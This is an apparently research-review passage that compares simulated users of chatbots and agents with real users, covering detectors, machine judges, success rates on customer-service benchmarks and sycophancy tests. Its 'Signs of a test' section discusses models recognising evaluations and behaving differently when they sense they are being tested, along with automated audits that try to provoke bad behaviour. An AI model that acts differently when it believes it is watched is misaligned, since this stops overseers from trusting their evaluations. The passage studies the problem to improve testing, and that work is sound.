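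Toxicity distinguished human from artificial replies on all three platforms. On X, the models also got hashtags and emojis wrong, while on Reddit and Bluesky the number and length of words mattered more. The better prompts corrected much of the formatting, and average word length then became the most useful feature. Differences in emotional language shrank but didn't disappear. A judge who had learned to look for odd hashtags would then have had to look for something else, as people did when models began to use slang.

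Replies that looked more human were often further in meaning from what the user had said. From 20 candidates, the researchers chose the one closest in meaning to the real reply and, separately, the one that looked most human. These were the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Someone simulating an online argument may have to choose between a convincing style and the right opinion. The comparison is a little unfair, since choosing by meaning requires the real reply, which nobody would have in an actual simulation.

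The task may explain some of what the classifier detected. The models had to write exactly one sentence and the real users didn't, which could account for part of the difference in length. Pagan and colleagues also suggest that human evaluators overlook deeper differences in emotion and meaning, citing *The Collective Turing Test*, in which readers recognised generated Reddit threads only 61% of the time. That may be true, but no person judged the replies in the computational test, and the Reddit threads came from different models and prompts.

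### Machine judges and simulated users

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and real users of a chatbot without asking for judgments of which were real. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chats, and gave language models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply. The models then had to write the user's next message or end the conversation. Nine models, each run with 46 prompts, produced 828,000 such messages for 2,000 conversations.

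The researchers measured 21 properties of each message, including length, punctuation, politeness, sentiment and grammatical structure, and checked how well the simulated values tracked the real ones across conversations. The match was weak, especially in grammar. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Simulation worked best for users who, like a language model, wrote politely, at length and with few typos.

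Ivey and colleagues asked 12 people, as well as the models, to write the next message in place of the real user. On vocabulary, meaning and style, these people matched the real users about as poorly as the models did. A low correlation therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to guess what a particular stranger will type next, and doesn't show that the simulated messages looked artificial. The people did better than the models only in grammar and in knowing when to stop. The models continued the conversation in 87% to 99% of cases, largely regardless of whether the real user had left.

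In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. They scored the models' messages with Pangram, a commercial detector that did about as well as the expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study of articles. Pangram estimates the likelihood that a person wrote a text, and the researchers averaged this score over 2,000 opening messages from each source, all between 50 and 200 tokens long.

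| Who wrote the opening messages | Average likelihood of a human writer |
|---|---|
| Real users | 90% |
| Trained user models | 77% to 80% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user | 3% |
| Three other prompted assistants | Below 1% |

Prompting the assistants to be brief and make occasional typos had almost no effect on the score. If Pangram's likelihoods are mostly close to 0% or 100%, they work roughly like pass rates. The formulas for d′ then imply that Pangram would pick the real user over GPT-4o about 99% of the time, but only about 62% over the best trained model.

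Naous and colleagues point out that detectors focus on assistant prose, which makes up most AI text. A high score for a trained user model may therefore mean that it writes like a person, or only that it no longer writes like an assistant. Pangram also judged only the opening message, so it couldn't detect a simulated user that never ends the conversation.

A language model used as a judge can reflect its developers' idea of a typical user. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model score messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. When the model compared real messages with synthetic ones, it chose the synthetic message in only 12% of pairs, and its scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.80).

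The 12% shows that real messages were usually shorter, more casual or less complete than synthetic ones, but not that the judge could recognise a real user who writes long, careful requests. Jeong and colleagues also raised the score by adjusting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with the user's role. At one setting, the average rose from 1.51 to 3.76. In full conversations, however, the same adjustment could exaggerate the user behaviour it was supposed to reproduce.

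*SimulatorArena*'s conversations contained more clues for a machine judge. *MIMESIS* reports only how far the judge's accuracy was from 50%, but the judge most likely identified the paper's best simulator about 89% of the time and Claude Opus 5, the strongest general model in the comparison, about 92%. If so, special training made the simulator only slightly harder for this judge to recognise.

### Where machine judges go wrong

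Language models, like people, can favour an answer because of its position. If a judge picks the first dialogue in 40% of pairs whatever it contains, and is right 75% of the time in the rest, its accuracy with balanced positions is only 65%. In *Inverse Turing Bench* the human appeared first in 274 pairs and second in 283, so a fixed preference for one position couldn't have produced a high score. It could have lowered one, which matters most for the scores near 60% for persona prompts. Running every pair in both orders, as *SimulatorArena* does, reveals this kind of preference.

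In *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPTZero was also less accurate when it labeled each transcript by itself (77.4%) than when it judged pairs (89.4%). Signal detection theory predicts most of this gap, since an unbiased judge with 77.4% accuracy on single transcripts should reach about 86% in a forced choice between two. The rest could come from a badly placed threshold, which affects only single judgments.

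The lower figure, 77.4%, is the relevant one for finding bots online, and even it overstates how useful a detector would be. If one account in twenty is a bot and a detector correctly classifies 77.4% of both bots and people, only about 15% of the accounts it flags would be bots, because there are so many more people to misclassify.

High accuracy may also reflect familiarity with the material. The BERT classifier in the computational test was trained on replies from the same models it was then tested on. The classifier that scored 78% in *Inverse Turing Bench* was trained on other conversations with the same witnesses, including the same persona. Even judges that received no examples may have had an advantage. Hager and colleagues note that the best ones were released after GPT-4.5 and the other witnesses, so their training data may have included those models' writing. A fairer test would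 pair each judge with witnesses released after it.

Unfamiliar systems cause the reverse problem. GPTZero performed poorly on ELIZA, and Zhang and colleagues' classifier lost its advantage in conversation when it was tested on new chatbots. A detector's failure to flag a new simulator is therefore weak evidence that the simulator resembles people, particularly if the simulator's developers trained it to avoid the style that detectors can detect.

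### Detectable to a program, noticeable to a person

If a machine judge reliably separates real from synthetic dialogues, the dialogues differ. Testing whether people miss that difference requires people and machines to judge the same material. *Beyond pass or fail* did this with written answers, and a sum of twelve simple features identified the human author far more often than people did. *Inverse Turing Bench* comes close to this comparison for dialogues, but its human judges asked questions during the conversations, while its machine judges only read them.

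People might learn to use some of these differences, such as whether a witness ever types a full stop, which anyone can check. But they are unlikely to learn to estimate the probability of each word to within a fraction of a per cent, or to remember the average word length of several thousand replies. A detector that relies on such measurements can therefore be right 90% of the time even when readers have missed nothing they could have seen.

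People can also ask questions, which a detector reading a finished transcript cannot do. In a separate live test by Zhang and colleagues, judges who could question both GPT-3.5-Turbo and a person identified the machine every time. The researchers suggest that judges may have recognized it because it declined to answer personal questions on the grounds that it was an AI program.

A researcher who wants a machine to stand in for human judges needs one that makes the same mistakes as people, as well as the same correct calls. High accuracy doesn't help with this and may hurt. Personas mislead Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, as they do people, but without a persona the models are right about 95% of the time, while interrogators were right less than 70% of the time. The 2024 machine judges were closer to human readers in accuracy, but GPT-4's verdicts matched the students' only 56% of the time and the interrogators'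 44% of the time. Researchers would have to compare a machine's verdicts with people's on each dialogue before using it to predict what people will notice.

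## If people cannot tell two dialogues apart, does an AI model behave the same in both?

An AI model may behave differently in two dialogues that people cannot tell apart, because its replies depend on what the user has written, not on how human the user seems to a reader. For example, two users can seem equally human even though one gives every detail at once and the other gives details only when asked. An assistant that succeeds with the first user may fail with the second.

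*SimulatorArena* therefore tests user simulators on realism, as judged by GPT-4o, and on a form of behavioural fidelity, which is whether an assistant does as well with simulated users as it did with real ones. To measure this fidelity, 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. The researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, such as one assistant's conversations about the hardest maths problems, and checked whether the ratings from simulated and real conversations put the groups in the same order.

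A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Giving the simulator a profile of the user it was imitating raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The profiles also made the messages more realistic. But a profile that covered only writing style had little effect on the correlation, which suggests that assistants handle differences in grammar and punctuation well. For maths, the most useful profile described only how the user interacted, such as how much they wrote, how often they asked for clarification and what feedback they gave.

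An assistant doesn't behave the same way with every real user either. In 34 cases, two people had worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of them only one person reached the right answer. A fair test therefore compares many real conversations with many simulated ones, rather than one dialogue with its copy. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the ratings. If a simulator raised every assistant's rating by two points, the correlation would still be perfect, although every assistant would look better than it is.

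### Success rates with real and simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the level directly. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Chopra and colleagues' study. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline bookings and retail orders for a customer, who is normally simulated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

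The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models that their developers had specially trained to behave like users or like people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

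The people in this study were playing customers, and the researchers kept only conversations that an automated check had approved for effort and role-playing. Real customers may be less careful, in which case the agent's success rate would probably be lower than 63.6%. The benchmark judges success mainly by whether the agent left the database in the expected state, and people considered their task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures. The comparison is still fair because the same rule applied to human and simulated customers, but it doesn't show how often customers got what they wanted.

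The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent in 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by several points, so the true gap could be from about one point to about 17. Even so, a developer who updated the simulator between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

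Seshadri and colleagues then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the retail tasks. There were three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. The level depended on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer: never, once, twice and so on. They measured the mismatch between people and simulator with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i|

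Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that were at level i.

With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Its average with simulated customers on these tasks was 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The calibration error was 15.1, but the averages differ by only about five points because mismatches at different success rates partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

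Some of this error would probably appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs give only a rough idea of how hard a task is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 15%, it will still fail all five runs 44% of the time, which puts the task in the hardest group. New runs of that task will tend to go better, whether the user is a person or the same simulator. Researchers could avoid this problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and another to compare simulated users with people.

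The calibration error was 11.7 for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Chance in the sorting can't explain the differences between groups, because they all did tasks from the same pool. A simulator can therefore be a tolerable substitute for some users and a poor one for others.

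The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the real ones. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the real conversations, compared with 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real users misunderstood things or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably work on how the agent carries out requests, and might neglect how it responds to a confused customer.

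### Reactions to the same message

Success rates don't show which of the user's reactions caused the difference. Ivey and colleagues also used a more precise method, in which they had a simulator continue a real conversation and compared its next message with the real user's, so that both messages followed the same history.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) did this with conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. A language model rated each customer message as 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) or 4 (deciding to buy), without distinguishing real messages from simulated ones.

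The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps closer to a purchase than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who never paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered buying in 21.9%, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and considered buying in 40.1%. In one example, the real customer wrote only "Busy", while the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

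Chen then told the simulator it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. This removed nearly all of the average bias, but simulated non-buyers remained slightly too interested (+0.10) and simulated buyers became too reluctant (−0.19), so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which people should be uninterested.

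This conclusion is too demanding, because a simulator has no information about who will buy. Suppose that after the same sales message, half the customers write "busy" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and pay. A simulator that imitated this group perfectly would also write "busy" half the time. It would seem too interested compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The same pattern appeared after the new instruction, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of a fault.

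Comparing responses to particular sales tactics gives more convincing evidence. After the agent praised the service, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones considered buying. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn that praising the service works much better than it does with real ones.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, asked a similar question about disagreement. The study used real conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed an opinion that the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The study summarises this as a stance gap:

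D = (simulated pushback after a challenge − after an endorsement) − (real pushback after a challenge − after an endorsement)

For Luna, D is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points. A D of zero would mean that the assistant's disagreement affected simulated and real users equally, even if one group was more argumentative in general.

Whether Luna objected depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as assessed by a machine judge, than it did for real users. When the assistant endorsed an opinion, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if the opinion was correct and 58.1% if it was wrong. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. In one dialogue, a user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while Luna, playing the same user, explained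 why it was mistaken.

The size of D depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often replied that the assistant had misunderstood the request. In a sample of these replies, about half were really insistence, and counting them as pushback shrinks D to between −8 and −5 points. One of two alternative machine judges found almost no gap. Other simulators were closer to real users in how sensitive they were to disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it was too argumentative overall but did react to the assistant's stance.

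These results matter for tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user disagrees. Luna objected to 48.8% of the assistant's incorrect challenges and real users to 23.8%, so an assistant tested with Luna would face far too much justified pressure. Huang warns that a simulated user like Luna applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, which tests whether the assistant can correct a mistake but not whether it can stand by a correct answer. The warning is fair but slightly overstated, because the assistant would also face about the right amount of unjustified pressure. Luna objected to 21.1% of the correct challenges and real users to 19.3%.

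Both studies compare what users wrote, so neither shows what the assistant would have done next. A different user message makes a different reply more likely but does not guarantee one.

### Frequencies that a single dialogue doesn't show

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examined differences in how often something happens. Judges who see only one or two dialogues at a time can miss these differences. For example, a user who thanks the assistant warmly is believable, even if the dialogue comes from an unrealistic set of a thousand in which every user does so.

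Liu and colleagues had seven simulators carry out the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations, then labelled every user message for things like the type of feedback it contained. Simulated users generally gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about their own lives. To measure how far apart two sets of labels are, the researchers used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of real messages in category i − share of simulated messages in category i|

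For feedback, the distance was about 45 percentage points when GPT-4o-mini played the user and 7 points when the user model that Naous and colleagues had trained on real users' messages did. The trained model had an advantage, because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on.

The same distance limits how well anyone can judge. If a judge sees one item at a time, and half of the items are real, then

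best possible accuracy = 50% + distance ÷ 2

A judge who knew only the type of feedback in a single message could be right at most about 73% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for the trained model.

A difference that is hard to see in single dialogues can matter a great deal to a developer. Suppose users correct the assistant in 40% of real sessions and 10% of simulated ones, and the sessions are otherwise alike. In 20% of corrected sessions, the assistant apologises and then repeats its mistake, a fault that appears only after a correction. The fault then appears in 8% of real sessions (0.4 × 0.2) and 2% of simulated ones (0.1 × 0.2).

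Now a judge sees one real and one simulated session and has to pick the real one. The judge knows that corrections are more common in real sessions and uses that clue as well as possible.

| Which session contains a correction? | How often this happens | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the real one | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | Always |
| Only the simulated one | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | Never |
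| Both or neither | 58% | Half the time |

The judge is right in 36% + 29% = 65% of pairs. Most people wouldn't know the clue and would do worse, perhaps no better than chance. Yet a developer who relied on the simulator would find only 20 faults in 1,000 sessions, a quarter of the 80 that real users would meet in the same number of sessions.

With a larger sample of 20 real and 20 simulated sessions, the judge could choose the batch with more corrections and be right about 99% of the time. A developer who knew the real correction rate could also fix the estimate by multiplying the 20% fault rate in corrected sessions by the 40% of real users who make corrections. This works only if simulated users correct the same kinds of mistakes in the same way as real users, and Huang's results suggest that some don't.

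Judges' failure to tell real and simulated dialogues apart would prove that behaviour is the same only if even the best possible judge could do no better than guess. The rate of a fault can't differ between the two sets by more than the total variation distance between the dialogues as a whole, including the assistant's replies. If the best possible judge could only guess, that distance would be zero and every fault would be equally common in both. But people are not the best possible judges, as the twelve-feature model in *Beyond pass or fail* showed. And even if the best possible judge were right only 55% of the time, a fault could still appear in 1% of simulated dialogues and 11% of real ones.

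### Content, timing and pressure

Judges often rely on style, but an assistant's success may depend more on what the user reveals, when they reveal it and how hard they press.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues give an example in which a person and a simulated customer each want to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, failed the identity check and had to try again. Later, when the agent asked which order it was, the person wasn't sure. The simulated customer answered in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and specified how it wanted the refund. Both conversations are believable, but the person took eight turns and the simulated customer took three, so only the person gave the agent much practice in dealing with someone who doesn't have the answers.

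Across the tasks, people wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Knowing about these differences would help a judge tell the two apart, but a simulator could learn to write short messages and still volunteer the right information at the right time.

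Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored how closely each simulator's communication style resembled people's. They also calculated a calibration error, which measures how realistic the resulting success rates were, much as Seshadri and colleagues did. For the 16 simulators in their main results, the correlation between style score and error works out at about −0.3 from the published scores. Simulators that wrote more like people had slightly smaller errors, but with so few simulators this could easily be chance. GPT-4o had the smallest error, 9.6 points, despite the fourth-lowest style score. Different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure.

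Style can still affect how an assistant behaves, however. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite changed the calibration error, reducing it for some groups. The agent's lower success rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English may also be partly due to how they wrote, although the speakers could have differed in other ways the researchers didn't measure. Features that a reader would call style can include information that the assistant uses or fails to use.

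### Small differences over many turns

A slight difference in each message can become a large one over a session. Suppose a real user has a 10% chance of objecting in any message, a simulated user has a 5% chance, and messages are independent. A judge who saw one message from each, and knew that real users object more often, would identify the real user 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But after 20 messages, 12% of real users and 36% of simulated ones would never have objected. The developer could not learn from those simulated sessions how the assistant handles objections.

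The effect can be greater when each message changes what comes next. If a simulated customer doesn't object to a wrong booking, the agent may treat it as correct for the rest of the conversation. If the real customer does object, the two conversations have less and less in common from that point.

But differences can also fade. A customer who leaves out the order number at first may give it when the agent asks, and the two conversations then continue in the same way. Whether differences grow or fade probably depends on the task, and there is little direct evidence. Chen expects the simulated customers' excessive interest to build up over a whole conversation but tested only one message at a time, always starting again from what the real customer had said. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also kept the excessive interest from building up.

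### Signs of a test

A model that recognises a simulated conversation as a test might behave differently as a result, for example by being more careful. This could happen even when people find nothing odd in the dialogue, because models sometimes detect differences that people miss, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *Inverse Turing Bench*. However, the researchers had asked it to find the human. Its success doesn't show that a model would detect a simulated customer while changing their flight, or that detecting one would change its behaviour.

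A model might also find the signs outside the user's messages, such as an invented company, a database with suspiciously few customers, or a task it saw during training. A person who reads only the conversation can't judge these signs. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because OpenAI had released it a month before τ-bench appeared, so it couldn't have learned the tasks in advance.

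If models behaved well mainly because they recognised tests, more realistic tests should uncover more bad behaviour. The evidence is mixed. Petri is Anthropic's tool for automated audits, in which one model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. With Petri 2.0, the realism of the audits changed but the models' behaviour barely did. In a 2026 study of critique refinement, a way of making audits more realistic, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell in GPT-5.5. Greater realism therefore doesn't predict whether bad behaviour will rise or fall. Both projects used machine judges to assess realism, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the improvement.

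OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this difficulty by checking the model's behaviour directly. For a developer who wants to know how often a fault will occur after release, it is useful to compare the fault's rate in simulation with its rate in real use. A simulation that looks artificial to a reader could still predict the real rate accurately.

### Better scores for worse simulators

Attempts to make simulated users more human can also make their effect on the agent less like that of real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. They instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

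| | Real customers | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |

The new prompt made the simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as intended. But they expressed uncertainty twice as often as real customers, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. The experiment was small, and another prompt might have worked better. Still, it shows why a developer can't assume that fixing the most visible differences will also bring the agent's success rates closer to its rates with people.

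In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures would expose a bad simulator. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games, and had simulated versions of those people work with a new agent. They then deliberately made the simulated users worse in ten ways. Some were told to approve broken work or to favour a particular agent. Others lost their requirements, stopped too early or pursued a different goal.

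The researchers applied measures of realism, consistency with the user's profile and similar qualities, adapted from *SimulatorArena*, *VISTA* and *SWE-Together*. Each set of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected favouritism towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' ranking. Simulated users told to accept broken work got better combined scores than those not told to, so a developer choosing a simulator by these scores would prefer one that overlooks the agent's mistakes.

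A fault in simulated users can raise their realism scores. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real users, so ending their sessions too early brought the message count closer to the real figure. Some realism scores rose as a result, even though the simulated users left before they could inspect the work and ask for corrections.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults. The same team chose the faults, though, so a test on faults chosen by someone else would be fairer. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more informative. They tested whether each simulator ranked agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, whether its simulated users behaved like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user stayed true to the person it represented. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* was best at ranking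 agents and the team's own simulator was best on the other two tests, so closer imitation of users didn't guarantee a better ranking of agents.

Programs produced all of these realism scores. None of the behavioural studies described here asked people how real the dialogues looked and also measured the assistant's behaviour in the same dialogues. They can't show, for example, whether the agent succeeded at a realistic rate with the simulated customers who fooled readers. They also don't show whether people notice when a simulated user gradually drifts out of character, or whether the assistant's behaviour changes before people notice the drift.
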